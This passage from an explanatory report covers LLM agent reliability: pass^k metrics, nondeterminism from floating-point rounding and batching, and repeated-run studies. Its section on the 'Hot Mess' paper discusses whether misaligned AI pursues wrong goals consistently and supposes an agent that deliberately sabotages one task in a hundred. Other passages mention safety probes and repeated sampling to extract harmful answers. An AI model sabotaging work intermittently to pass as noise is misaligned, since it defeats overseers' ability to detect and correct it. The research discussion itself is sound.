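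Since pass^k is at least μ^k, this misreading can only overstate the agent's reliability. If the retail tasks in *τ-bench* were representative of a shop's customers, the GPT-4o agent would have handled eight customers in a row correctly about 2% of the time, not 25%. The true rate can be closer to pass^k when customers ask for nearly the same thing, for example after a shop has charged everyone the wrong price.

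*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines reliability as the probability that a model will correctly handle a given number of future tasks drawn from the operational profile, which is the measure that matters for a queue of customers. In the simplest version of its calculation, testers start with a probability distribution for μ and update it on the results. If they initially treat every value of μ as equally likely and the agent then handles 8 of 10 different requests correctly, their estimate of μ becomes 75%. Using that estimate alone would put the chance that the next eight customers' requests all succeed at 0.75^8, or 10%, but the full distribution puts it at 17%. Long runs of successes are more likely than the single estimate implies because μ may be much higher than 75%, which would raise the chance of success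 for all eight customers.

### Later variants

Some uses don't require every attempt to succeed. G-Pass@k counts a set of k attempts as a success if at least a chosen share of them succeed. With a share of one half and k = 8, agent A scores 99% and agent B still scores 80%. The measure is the same as pass@k when the share is low enough that one success suffices, and the same as pass^k when the share is 100%.

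An average can also hide changes in individual tasks. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) sorts tasks into those that an agent solves on every attempt, on some attempts and never. One agent had a pass@10 of about 78% and a pass^10 of about 36%, so it solved roughly 42% of its tasks only sometimes. To compare two versions of an agent, the paper counts the tasks that become consistently solved and the tasks that are no longer consistently solved. With 30 such gains and 10 losses, for example, McNemar's test gives (30 − 10)²/(30 + 10) = 10. Values above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time if gains and losses were equally likely. A second test, Wilcoxon's, also takes smaller changes into account, such as a rise from one success in three attempts to two.

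Gupta's *ReliabilityBench* repeats tasks under varied conditions. It rephrases requests, adds irrelevant details and makes the agent's tools fail at a chosen rate, then reports pass^k for each combination. This covers more of what happens in use, but the experiments included only two attempts per combination, so they provide little evidence about long runs of successes.

The pass@k formula applies to safety with failures in place of successes, because someone who wants a harmful answer can keep asking until an attempt works. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) repeats the same prompt and treats each answer as an independent trial with a fixed chance of being unsafe. If a model has a 1% chance of giving a harmful answer to any prompt, 100 attempts per prompt will get at least one harmful answer on about 63% of prompts, compared with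 1% if the model always fails on 1% of prompts and never on the others.

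## Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same answer

At temperature zero, the sampling draw s no longer matters, but a model can still give different replies to the same request because the serving conditions e can change. The input x and the weights w determine which numbers the computer adds, while e can affect the order in which it adds them.

### The order of addition

Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent, and round after each addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it gets 1,004 and rounds to 1,000. The same happens when it adds each of the other two 4s, so the total is 1,000. If it adds the numbers in pairs instead, 1,000 + 4 still rounds to 1,000, but 4 + 4 gives 8. The total is then 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. The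 exact answer is 1,012.

Language models commonly run in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. BF16 has no number between 1 and 1.0078125. Adding the two small numbers first gives a total of 1.0078125, while adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives a total of 1. In FP32, a 32-bit format, both orders give the same result. FP32 also rounds, but its errors are about 65,000 times smaller.

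### Other people's requests

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) shows that varying answers mostly don't come from a graphics processor (GPU) adding numbers in whatever order its many cores finish, though this is a common explanation. The GPU programs that carry out a model's operations, called kernels, rarely let cores add to a shared total that way. When a GPU multiplies the same two matrices 1,000 times, every result is identical to the last bit. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) likewise found identical results from identical inputs when the hardware, software, number format and division of work between GPUs stayed the same, except with certain kernels for models with compressed weights.

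The result can change with the size of the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. A large batch has enough work for each core to calculate whole sums by itself. In a small batch, some cores would otherwise be idle, so the kernel may split each sum between several cores and then add their subtotals. In the three-digit example, a busy server would get 1,000 and a quiet one 1,010. Each result is repeatable for a given batch size, but the kernel lacks batch invariance because a request's result depends on which other requests the server processes with it.

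The batch can also affect the result less directly. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that serving software switches between kernels depending on how many tokens the batch contains, and two kernels that compute the same sum can round it differently. The software also reuses work from earlier turns of a conversation if it is still in memory, which can group the additions differently.

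An operator who recorded every batch could therefore replay an answer exactly. Shoppers can't see the other customers' requests, so the variation looks random to them.

### From a near-tie to a different refund

Rounding differences rarely matter when one token is far ahead, but they can change which token ranks first when two are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues recorded a case in which the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one set-up, while in another "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The first lead corresponds to a gap of about 0.125 between the two tokens' scores. BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so one rounding step would be enough to close the gap if the scores were in that range.

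Suppose the shop's agent has written "The larger saving comes from the". It gives "return" a score of 12.5625 and "exchange" 12.5, which are adjacent values in BF16. If no other token has a meaningful probability, the probabilities are 51.6% and 48.4%. At temperature zero the agent writes "return" and refunds 54.04. An hour later, the message, weights and settings are the same, but the server is less busy, the sums round differently and the two scores swap. The agent now writes "exchange", continues from that mistake and refunds 41.64.

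Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured which tokens are most exposed to this. They ran exam questions 50 times each alongside other randomly chosen questions, using four models and four kinds of GPU. Token probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8 varied most from run to run, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved. The underlying scores varied by similar amounts everywhere, so the difference comes from the softmax formula. With two candidate tokens and a gap of d between their scores,

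p = 1/(1 + exp(−d)),

and a small change δ in the gap changes p by about p(1 − p)δ. If δ is 0.1, a probability of 50% moves by 2.5 percentage points, 80% moves by 1.6 points and 99% moves by only 0.1 points.

Most tokens stay the same between runs, but a longer answer has more chances for one to change. If each token had a one-in-1,000 chance of changing, a 200-token answer would stay the same 82% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer would almost never stay the same.

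The same shifts affect sampling at higher temperatures. In the toy support agent, a random number below 0.637 leads to an order lookup, and one in the range just above that leads to escalation. If rounding moves the boundary to 0.645, a draw of 0.64 leads to a lookup instead of escalation, even with the same seed.

### A thousand answers to one prompt

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero. The answers, each 1,000 tokens long, came in 80 different versions, and the most common appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. From the 103rd, 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". Both are true, so a test of factual accuracy would have counted neither as a failure.

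The company then replaced the kernels for three operations with batch-invariant ones, and all 1,000 answers were identical.

- **RMSNorm**, which rescales the numbers inside the network. The new kernel adds up each token's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size.
- **Matrix multiplication.** One fixed kernel configuration handles every batch size. This costs about 20% in speed compared with Nvidia's standard library.
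- **Attention**, which combines information from earlier tokens. These sums can be so long that splitting them is worthwhile, so the new kernel fixes the size of each part instead of the number of parts. It always divides 1,000 entries into three parts of 256 and one of 232, however many cores are free.

In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 seconds with the first deterministic version. An improved attention kernel reduced this to 42 seconds.

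### Effects on accuracy

Yuan and colleagues tested four models at temperature zero in 12 set-ups, which varied the type of GPU (two types), the number of GPUs (two or four) and the batch size (8, 16 or 32). Two of the models were reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering. The table shows results on AIME'24, a mathematics competition with 30 problems.

| Model | Standard deviation of accuracy in BF16 (points) | The same in FP32 | Typical standard deviation of answer length in BF16 (tokens) |
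|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 0 | 9,190 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 0 | 9,349 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 211 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 119 |

A standard deviation of 9.15 points is about what we would expect if a coin toss decided whether each of the 30 answers was correct (√(0.25/30) ≈ 9.1 points), although an estimate from 12 set-ups is rough. On a test with 500 problems, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of only 1.04 points. In BF16, its text still differed between set-ups on over 90% of those problems, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

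FP32 takes twice the memory and time of BF16. Yuan and colleagues therefore developed LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each calculation. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged. They also suggest sampling many answers at a higher temperature and averaging the scores. With 64 samples per AIME problem in BF16, the standard deviation between set-ups was below 0.9 points for all four models.

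Those set-ups differed in hardware as well as batch size. Xin and colleagues isolated the effect of load by giving 1,319 school mathematics problems to the same servers at three levels of traffic.

| Model | Problems whose text changed | Problems whose final answer changed | Accuracy at the three loads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 790 | 33 | 93.7%, 93.9%, 94.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 484 | 16 | 94.7%, 94.9%, 94.6% |

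Load therefore changed the first model's final answer on 2.5% of the problems, but accuracy moved by only 0.3 points because the gains and losses nearly cancelled. A company that tracks only average accuracy would hardly notice the change, though individual customers could get different answers.

The effect of batch size on the amount of variation is less clear. Fu and colleagues found more variation in larger batches, while Yuan and colleagues found more in smaller ones. But they measured different things. Fu and colleagues changed the other requests in a batch on one GPU, whereas Yuan and colleagues also compared servers with different numbers of GPUs.

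### Probes of a model's internal activity

Some companies monitor their models with probes, small classifiers that read a network's internal activity and flag, for example, attempts at misuse. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) tested whether rounding also affects these probes. Khatri trained 768 probes on three models with 4 to 8 billion weights, then changed the batch size or number format and compared the probes' classifications of the same examples.

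When the probes read the last token of the prompt, only 0.076% of verdicts changed, but by the 20th generated token, 2.8% did. Almost all of that increase came from differences in the generated text. About 0.15% of verdicts changed where the two runs had matching tokens at the points Khatri checked, compared with 12.9% where the tokens differed. Changing only the batch size in BF16 altered the first generated token in 2.1% of cases. By the 20th token, 25% of the pairs of runs had different tokens in BF16, and none did in FP32.

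Most of the changes again did not show up in average accuracy. At the 20th token, accuracy moved by about 0.3 points, while the share of verdicts that changed was nine times as large. The probes classified film reviews and spam messages, which are easier to classify than most safety cases, so a safety monitor with more borderline cases could be less stable.

### Who offers deterministic inference

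vLLM and SGLang, two open-source programs for inference (running a trained model to get answers), both offer deterministic modes that build on work by Thinking Machines Lab. In late 2026, vLLM's documentation page, *Batch Invariance*, still describes its mode as a beta version. The mode supports Nvidia, AMD and Intel hardware, and vLLM also has a version for Huawei's chips. SGLang added its mode in September 2025. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% and recommends the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

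Among AI laboratories, DeepSeek has published the most extensive effort to make model outputs reproducible. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes batch-invariant kernels used from pretraining through inference and reports that they add minimal overhead. Customers of closed commercial services have had weaker assurances. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's 2024 documentation, which offered a seed setting but promised only "mostly consistent" results. A provider may also replace a model without changing its name.

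The deterministic modes don't always work. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) compared the scores for every possible next token, bit by bit, while varying the batch and other conditions. With Llama-3.1-8B, vLLM's mode passed every comparison, and SGLang's passed with one of its two attention kernels. With Gemma3-4B, both modes failed some comparisons of every kind. When only the batch changed, the scores from vLLM's mode matched in 193 or 242 of 296 comparisons, depending on the attention kernel. vLLM's list of validated models includes Gemma 2 but not Gemma 3. The researchers' own system, Vosti, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, and they used computer-checked proofs to show that batching and stored work can't change its results.

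Speed has been the main obstacle to deterministic output. *CoRun* (2026) found that batch-invariant kernels reduced the number of tokens a server produced per second by up to 74%. *LLM-42* (2026) gives an example of a server that produced 845 tokens a second while handling ten ordinary requests. Adding one request that needed determinism forced the whole batch to use the slower kernels, and the rate fell to about 415 tokens a second.

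Xin and colleagues reduced this slowdown considerably. They found that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that results vary because the software switches between them. Their system, Detent, fixes the choice of kernels in advance to suit the expected traffic. With Detent, a typical token took 1.01 to 1.22 times as long as with standard settings, compared with 1.6 to 6.3 times for SGLang's deterministic mode and 2.8 to 10.3 times for vLLM's. Some of the worst figures came from overloaded servers. Detent can also become slow if the traffic differs from what its operators expected. In the worst case, settings tuned for another kind of traffic took four times as long as the right ones.

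All these guarantees have limits. With Detent, for instance, outputs match only while the model, hardware, software and settings stay the same, so moving the shop's agent to a different kind of GPU could still turn a correct refund into a wrong one.

### The case for removing the variation

The simplest benefit of batch invariance is that a tester can reproduce a failure from a busy server on an idle machine, without recreating the traffic.

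Audits also become easier. If a customer disputes a refund, an auditor with the same model and server setup can rerun the request and compare the output bit for bit. On an ordinary server, the auditor would need to know what else was in each batch.

Another benefit is in reinforcement learning, where the model first writes answers on a serving system and a separate training program then recalculates the probability of each token before adjusting the weights. If the two programs round differently, the model in effect learns from answers written by a slightly different model. In one experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, this mismatch made the model's reward collapse partway through training. Making the two calculations identical prevented the collapse, but so did a standard statistical correction.

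Xin and colleagues saw a similar collapse in a training recipe already known to be unstable. With standard software, the model's success rate on AIME problems fell from 29.2% to 8.5%. Training with Detent stayed stable but took 18% longer per token.

### The case against a single fixed answer

Joshi and colleagues argue that a language model represents a range of possible answers, and that fixing one answer per prompt hides this range. Their strongest example is a model that might give a dangerous answer to a certain prompt once in 200 attempts. A developer who tests it only at temperature zero could see the same harmless answer every time and conclude that the prompt is safe. Determinism also helps attackers, because a successful attack will work every time it is repeated.

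They distinguish bitwise determinism, where every run gives identical output, from two looser goals. Distributional reproducibility means different answers appear with the same frequencies each time. Semantic stability means the wording may vary but the meaning or outcome stays the same. They consider the two looser goals more useful in general, but accept that bitwise determinism is extremely valuable for debugging and some audits.

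Most of this objection applies only to testing a single answer, and developers can test many while still using batch-invariant kernels. SGLang's deterministic mode accepts a separate sampling seed for each request, even above temperature zero. A developer can try 1,000 seeds to see the range of answers, then replay any dangerous one exactly. Rounding differences are a poor substitute for such a test because they mostly affect near-ties between tokens. At temperature zero, they are therefore unlikely to reveal an answer that begins with an improbable token.

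### Repeatably wrong

A deterministic system can still be wrong every time, and Qin and colleagues state explicitly that such a system would meet their definition. In the tests by Xin and colleagues, SGLang's deterministic mode gave exactly the same text at every load. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, it got 93.6% of the mathematics problems right, and the other 84 answers were marked wrong at every load. Some of those 84 may reflect mistakes in the answer key, since accuracy was above 96% on a corrected version of the test.

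If the shop's agent refunds 41.64 at temperature zero on a batch-invariant server, the mistake behaves like a Bohrbug and recurs on every identical rerun, however busy the server is. On an ordinary server, a retry might resolve a near-tie correctly, but it could just as easily turn a correct answer into a wrong one. On the batch-invariant server, the shop's engineers can at least rerun the same case after each change and attribute any difference to that change.

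## Measurements of repeated success and failure in agents, 2024 to 2026

Since 2024, researchers have run agents repeatedly on the same tasks to see how many failures happen on every run and how many happen only on some. The results vary a lot. In one test of computer-use agents, an agent solved about 42% of the tasks on some runs but not others. In a test of industrial data analysis, every agent failed most of the tasks on all three attempts.

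### A score for outcome consistency

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, running every task five times. It used 165 tasks from GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that involve web browsing and file handling, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from *τ-bench*.

If p is the share of runs that succeed on a task, the outcome consistency of that task is (2p − 1)². The formula comes from the variance of a result that is either 0 or 1, which is p(1 − p) and never exceeds 0.25. Dividing by this maximum and subtracting from 1 gives

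1 − p(1 − p)/0.25 = 1 − 4p + 4p² = (2p − 1)².

With five runs, a task scores 1 if all results match, 0.36 if one differs from the other four, and 0.04 if they split three to two. The agent's score is the average over all tasks.

Agents A, B and C from the pass@k and pass^k example all succeed on 80% of attempts, but their scores differ. Agent A has the same chance of success on every task and scores 0.36. Agent B always gets the same result when it repeats a task and scores 1. Agent C is consistent on only half of the tasks and scores 0.52.

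These scores use the true values of p. When p is estimated from k runs per task, the score is too high by 4p(1 − p)/k on average. With five runs per task, an agent with p = 0.5 on every task would score 0.2 instead of 0, and agent A would score about 0.49.

An agent that fails every task also has a perfect consistency score of 1, so consistency needn't rise with accuracy. If an agent's chance of success on every task improved from 20% to 50% and then to 80%, its consistency would fall from 0.36 to 0, then return to 0.36. Only an average accuracy close to 0% or 100% guarantees high consistency. At 10% or 90%, the true score can't be below 0.64.

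### Little improvement in 24 months

The 15 models came out between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Accuracy rose substantially over that time, but outcome consistency stayed low and improved little. Rabanser and colleagues also calculated an overall reliability score from consistency, robustness to changed conditions and how well the agents predicted their own success. This score rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

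Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a task. A simpler explanation for some of this may be that a weak model can score as consistent under the formula by failing every time.

The agents usually took similar kinds of action in each run, but in a different order. Their use of computing resources also varied considerably, especially on GAIA. In the airline tasks, they most often broke the rules by charging or refunding the wrong amount.

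The researchers set the temperature to zero to exclude sampling, and attributed the remaining variation to numerical effects, such as server load changing how results are rounded. But reasoning models don't let customers set the temperature, so they ran with their providers' default settings, and their variation includes the sampling draw s as well as the serving conditions e. The input x may also have varied, because the simulated customer's wording in *τ-bench* and the contents of web pages can change between runs. The scores show how often results changed, but can't be used to determine how much each source contributed.

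### Faulty tasks that look like repeatable failures

The original set of airline tasks had 50 tasks, but Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of them in 2025. Rabanser and colleagues based their main results on the other 26. The results page for Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* describes several kinds of error:

- answer keys with wrong values, such as incorrect passenger details;
- answer keys that contradict the airline's policy, for example by requiring a cancellation that the policy forbids;
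- ambiguous or incomplete instructions;
- tasks that refer to past dates, which makes the requested actions impossible.

Suppose the answer key requires the agent to cancel a flight that the policy doesn't allow it to cancel. An agent that correctly refuses on all five runs fails every time, so its success rate on the task is 0% and its outcome consistency is 1. This looks exactly like a Bohrbug, but the fault is in the test, and retraining the agent to pass would make it worse.

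Flawed tasks can distort both accuracy and consistency. If agent A kept its 80% accuracy on the 26 sound tasks but could never pass the other 24, its measured accuracy would fall to 42%, while its measured consistency would rise from 0.36 to 0.67. An ambiguous task can lower measured consistency, because the agent may choose the expected meaning on some runs and another reasonable meaning on others.

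Accuracy was much higher on the corrected set than on the full set, but consistency didn't improve reliably. The agents' stated confidence also matched their results better, since confident, correct answers were no longer marked wrong because of errors in the answer key.

### Bias and variance in one fixed model

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked whether a very capable AI system that does something its developers didn't intend would consistently pursue a wrong goal or behave erratically. To study this, they divided models' errors into bias, the part that repeats across attempts, and variance, the part that changes.

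Hägele and colleagues measured variance with the weights fixed, whereas statisticians normally measure it by training a model many times. They generally collected at least 30 answers to each question, with a new sampling seed each time. For multiple-choice questions, they also changed the worked examples shown before the question. The variance they measured therefore comes from the sampling draw s and partly from the input x, not from the training seed.

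The simplest case is a unit test that an agent's code passes with probability p. If passing counts as 1 and failing as 0, the average squared distance from a pass is 1 − p, which splits into

1 − p = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term on the right is the squared bias and the second is the variance. The paper's "error-incoherence" is the total variance over all questions divided by the total error. Applied to whole tasks, this measure is 80% for agent A, 0% for agent B and 60% for agent C.

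For multiple-choice questions, the main measure uses the probabilities that the model assigns to the options. The error is the average of −ln f, where f is the probability given to the correct option. If there are two options and f is 90% on one attempt and 10% on the next, the error is 1.20. The paper averages the two attempts using a geometric mean, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1, which gives each option 50%. The bias is therefore −ln 0.5 = 0.69, and the variance is the remaining 0.51, or 42% of the error.

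This measure can record variance even when a model never answers correctly. A model that switches between three wrong options fails every time, so its outcome consistency would be 1, but its answers vary.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

The experiments covered Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. They included science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. In every setting, variance made up a larger share of the error on questions that led the models to reason for longer or take more actions.

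Harder questions usually require more reasoning, so difficulty could explain this. Hägele and colleagues therefore also compared attempts at the same question. They split the attempts at each science question at the median reasoning length, and those at each programming task at the median number of actions. The two groups had similar accuracy, but variance made up a much larger share of the error in the longer attempts. This doesn't prove that the extra length caused the inconsistency, because reasoning that has gone wrong may both run longer and lead to a less predictable answer.

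Telling a model to reason for longer improved accuracy and slightly reduced the share of error due to variance in every model except Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues think larger reasoning budgets may help models go back and correct mistakes. Averaging the answers from several attempts reduced the variance in proportion to the number of attempts and left the bias unchanged. The researchers point out that this is impractical for many agents, which can't undo their actions and start again.

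Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion weights, larger models made fewer errors overall. On easy questions, variance became a smaller share of the error as model size increased. On the hardest questions, its share stayed about the same or rose with size because bias fell faster than variance, but this trend was noisy.

In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a step-by-step method for finding the minimum of a mathematical function. The larger networks got closer to the minimum, but a larger share of their remaining error was variance. They learned the right target faster than they learned to follow a long path to it consistently.

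### Accidents or consistent pursuit of a wrong goal

Hägele and colleagues infer that future AI systems will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents through unpredictable behaviour, but are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. They argue that it takes considerable effort to make a language model act like an optimiser (a system that steers towards one goal), and that variation builds up over a long series of actions unless something corrects it.

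The researchers discuss an important exception to this inference. Their tasks had clear objectives that they considered correctly specified. If developers accidentally train a system towards a wrong objective, greater capability could make it pursue that objective more consistently. The researchers therefore conclude that work on badly specified goals becomes more important.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that the measure depends only on the proportions of bias and variance in a model's error, not on the error's size. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent although it almost never makes a mistake, while a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. Neither result is much evidence of whether a system can carry out a long plan.

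One of the paper's authors accepted part of this criticism in the discussion of *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The author also agreed that some of the writing overstated the implications, especially for superintelligence. The study did not measure whether the errors within a single attempt fit together.

This gap matters for AI systems that hide their intentions. One criticism in the post is that the paper assumes there are no such systems. Sohl-Dickstein, another co-author of the paper, replies that a deceptive system would consistently achieve the wrong outcome, so its errors would appear as bias. That is true if the system acts on its hidden goal in most attempts. But if an agent deliberately sabotages a task in one attempt out of 100 and does it correctly in the other 99, the formula for a single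 test attributes 99% of its error to variance, even if every act of sabotage serves the same purpose.

The critics also dispute the evidence on model size. Sohl-Dickstein answers that the share of variance rose with intelligence in two of three settings. One was the experiment with small networks, and the other was a survey that asked people to rank AI models, humans, animals and organisations by intelligence and coherence. Only the third tested real language models, and its results were mixed. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experimental results can't establish the conclusion because they also fit an explanation unrelated to the particular models.

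The finding about long reasoning is stronger because it appeared across several models and kinds of task. Resampling often changes a wrong answer after long reasoning, but that doesn't show what a system was trying to do when it failed.

### What makes a computer-use agent inconsistent

In April 2026, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested whether removing sampling randomness makes agents reliable, as it should if sampling causes most of their inconsistency. They used OSWorld, a set of tasks that agents carry out on a computer desktop. They ran three smaller models at temperature zero with batch-invariant inference and compared their pass^3 (success on all three runs) with the figure under ordinary sampling.

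| Model | pass^3 with sampling | pass^3 without sampling | Average success without sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 22.2% | 16.6% | 29.3% |
| OpenCUA | 12.5% | 18.0% | 25.9% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 15.2% | 20.5% | 29.0% |

Two models became more reliable and one became less so. Pass^3 was 8 to 13 points lower than the average success rate. The two would have been equal if the runs had been identical, so something outside the model must still have differed between runs, perhaps the timing of a screenshot.

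Clearer instructions had a more consistent effect. An agent may interpret a vague request in several reasonable ways, only one of which passes the test. The researchers rewrote the instructions to include the success criteria from the grading scripts. In another experiment, a simulated user explained what was wrong after a failed attempt and let the agent try again up to five times.

| Model | pass^3 with original instructions | With clearer instructions | With feedback and retries |
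|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.4% | 57.6% | 63.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 67.3% | 70.6% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 35.7% | 38.2% | 63.4% |

GPT-5 was slightly more reliable with one attempt and clearer instructions (57.6%) than with up to five retries in which it learned only that it had failed (55.7%). The gains would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because users don't have a grading script to help them write instructions or give feedback.

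The researchers also gave GPT-5 a plan based on its earlier successes and failures and refined the plan once, which raised its pass^3 from 57.6% to 65.1%. The same method did not help Claude, whose score went from 67.3% to 66.2%. A better plan or a clearer task may therefore help an unreliable agent more than a fixed sampling seed would.

### Failures that recur on every attempt

Peng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *DMAIC-Bench*, found a much more persistent kind of failure. They gave 13 agents three attempts at each of 97 tasks based on industrial quality control. For example, an agent might have to check whether a measuring gauge is accurate enough before analysing the measurements. If the gauge fails, the agent should stop or take a different route.

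Each agent completed between 23% and 37% of tasks in at least one of three attempts, and between 10% and 29% in all three. The agent with the 37% rate failed the other 63% of tasks on every attempt. An agent with an independent 30% chance of success on each attempt, on every task, would have failed only 34% of tasks all three times.

Much of the agents' difficulty was in stopping. Each case where they should have stopped was paired with one at the same point in the work where different data made it right to continue. On first attempts, the agents chose correctly in 92% of the cases where they should have continued, but in only 19% of those where they should have stopped or changed course. In 174 cases, an agent correctly reported a failed check and then ran the analysis that the failure ruled out.

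Eighteen tasks required the agent to switch to another analysis. Eleven of the 13 agents had no such task that they completed correctly on all three attempts, and the best agent had two. Retrying is nearly useless against failures like these, which behave much like Bohrbugs, software bugs that recur reliably under the same conditions.

Changing the input was more effective for one model. When Peng and colleagues told the agents that a justified decision to stop counted as completing the task, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy on decisions to stop or change course rose from 23% to 79%, while the other 12 agents stayed below 50%. But GPT-6 Astra now stopped too often, and its accuracy on decisions to continue fell from 82% to 67%.

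Some of these failures depend on a strict automatic scoring rule, under which an agent fails if it runs a forbidden calculation, even if its report leaves out the result. Human experts reviewed a sample of reports and estimated that the reports relied on invalid evidence in 47% of the cases where the agent should have stopped, with a margin from 31% to 61%. By the experts' standard, the agents handled half of these cases correctly, compared with 17% under the automatic rule. A company that checks only the final report would therefore count far fewer repeatable failures than one that audits every step.

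### Easy questions asked many times

The newest of these measurements, from November 2026, covers stronger models and simpler tasks. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Each model answered every question six times, each time in a single turn without tools, so the exam tests models rather than complete agents.

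The questions form 136 families, each with four versions of similar difficulty. Under the strictest measure, a model passes a family only if it answers all four versions correctly on four attempts each, or 16 times in total. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt but averaged 86% on the strictest measure.

The published scores show how much of this failure was repeatable. The table's three middle columns describe four attempts at a single question and add up to 100%.

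| Model | Right on one attempt | Wrong on all four | Mixed results | Right on all four | Right on all 16 in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 2.1% | 0.4% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 2.1% | 2.3% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 3.0% | 3.2% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 4.7% | 3.8% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 16.4% | 31.0% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

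Nearly all of GPT-6.2 Astra's failures recurred on every attempt. If its errors had been independent, it would have answered correctly 16 times in a row only about 70% of the time (0.978^16), but it did so 92.4% of the time. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the weakest model, had mixed results on almost twice as many questions as it always got wrong. On average across the 18 models, Kelly and colleagues attribute about half of the shortfall on the strict measure to questions that a model got wrong on all six attempts, and the rest to questions it got right only sometimes.

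For the best models, most of the drop in score from a single attempt to the strict measure comes from asking four versions of the question. Asking the same question four times lowered the top five models' scores by only 0.3 to 1.9 percentage points, so a company that repeats a test without varying it would miss most of the drop.

More reasoning made the models more reliable. Gemini 4 Carbon's score on the strict measure rose from 63.1% at low effort to 80.5% at high effort. The gain was large for mathematical and rule-based questions but only 3.1 points for questions about reading images. Across all models, mistakes in visual perception caused about 73% of wrong answers.

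These failure rates don't apply to easy questions in general, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong during development. Individual human testers also made mistakes, answering 90.8% of the original versions in the final set correctly, a lower rate than the best models achieved on a single attempt.

### Slightly different versions of a task

A repeatable failure can depend on small details. Among the 12 best models in the test by Kelly and colleagues, in 61% to 85% of the families with any failure, the model failed on only one of the four versions and answered the other three correctly every time. So if the shop's agent always miscalculates one refund, an engineer can't assume that it will get similar refunds wrong, or that it will get them right.

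Different models also tended to fail on the same version. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version, which received 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts. The other three versions together received 11 in 324. The version that most models failed has a high difficulty in Eckhardt and Lee's terms, so a vote among models would probably get it wrong.

Studies of agents disagree about which changes affect them most. Rabanser and colleagues found that most agents coped well with tool failures and changed data formats, but many were sensitive to rewording of the instructions. *Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) found that agents that handled rewording well still had trouble when the task's surroundings changed. However, Raj, Krishna and colleagues made more severe changes to the surroundings. In one programming test,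 they moved the problem description into a simulated issue tracker, so the agent had to find it before starting work. Rabanser and colleagues mostly changed details such as field names and date formats.

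## Combining inputs, sampling and training in one risk model

Repeated tests measure how often an agent's results change. A company that plans to use the agent for a year also needs to forecast how many failures to expect and whether they will come one at a time or all together. This requires combining the four quantities in F(x, w, s, e) in the order they take their values.

### Three layers

1. In the outer layer, a training run produces the weights w, which then stay the same for every task.
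2. In the middle layer, each task brings an input x from the demand profile and serving conditions e.
3. In the inner layer, each attempt at a task brings a new sampling draw s.

Averaging from the inside out gives three failure probabilities:

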